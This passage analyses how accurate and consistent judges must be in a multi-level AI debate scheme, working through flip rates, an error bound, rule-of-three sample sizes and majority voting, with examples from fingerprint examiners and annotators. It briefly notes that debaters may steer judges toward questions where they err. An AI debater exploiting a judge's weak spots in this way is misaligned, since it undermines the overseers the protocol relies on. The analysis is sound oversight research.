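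The inequality does not apply if judges can decline to answer. Most of the fingerprint examiners' changed decisions ended in "inconclusive". An examiner may reasonably call a borderline print inconclusive one time and give a definite answer another time, so such a change doesn't prove that either decision was wrong.

A low flip rate does not show that the verdicts are right, because judges can make the same mistake twice. Ulery and colleagues retested examiners after seven months on pairs where the examiners had wrongly ruled out a match, and the examiners repeated 30% of those errors. A retest alone would have revealed the other 70% as inconsistent, but the repeated errors would have looked like reliable verdicts.

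An average accuracy of 90% is compatible with any baseline flip rate from zero to 18%. The rate is zero if the judge always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong and the rest right, and 18% if it has a 10% chance of error on every question.

Consistency is an imperfect measure of the quality of people's work because someone can apply a bad rule consistently. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a scheme in which a company gives annotators some items twice and bases their pay partly on how often their two labels for the same item match. The scheme doesn't need experts to supply correct answers, and it would catch people who click at random. But it would also reward an annotator who always chose the longer response.

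### How accurate the judge has to be

The $\rho^d$ bound gives a target for the judge's error rate $\varepsilon$. In the three-level drug debate with ρ = 4, the bound is $64\varepsilon$, so keeping the top error below 10% requires

$$\varepsilon < \frac{0.10}{64} \approx 0.16\%.$$

A judge who met this target would give opposite verdicts to two equivalent wordings at most about 0.31% of the time. The experimenter could therefore reject many judges without knowing any correct answers. The 18% baseline in the drug study is nearly 60 times this limit, and even a 2% baseline would be more than six times the limit.

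Showing that a judge meets the target requires questions with known answers. If the judge answers $n$ such questions without a mistake, the rule of three says that one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/n$. This follows from the chance that a judge with error rate $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes, $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/\varepsilon$. For the target above,

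$$n \approx \frac{3}{0.0015625} = 1{,}920.$$

So the judge has to give 1,920 correct answers in a row. Most acceptable judges would fail this test. A judge whose error rate was half the limit would pass only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a judge could be wrong only about once in 8,600 questions. The experimenter could allow one mistake, but the test would then need about 3,040 questions.

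The 1,920 judgements also have to be independent, so 120 people answering the same 16 questions would not be enough. If everyone finds the same questions easy, their correct answers are weak evidence of how people would do on a seventeenth. The questions and their wordings would have to resemble the ones that trained debaters produce.

Even a perfect score would show only that the error rate is low on average, but the bound assumes that it is below $\varepsilon$ for every question at the bottom of the debate, including the ones a debater steers towards.

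The obvious way to reach the target is to ask several judges each question and take a majority vote. Nine judges who are each right 90% of the time would meet it if their mistakes were independent and every question were equally hard. Voting helps much less when the mistakes cluster on close calls. When Bellibatlu and colleagues combined five runs of their agent by majority vote, its rate of disagreement with itself fell from 8.7% to 5.3%. It would have fallen to about 0.2% if the agent had been equally inconsistent on every decision.
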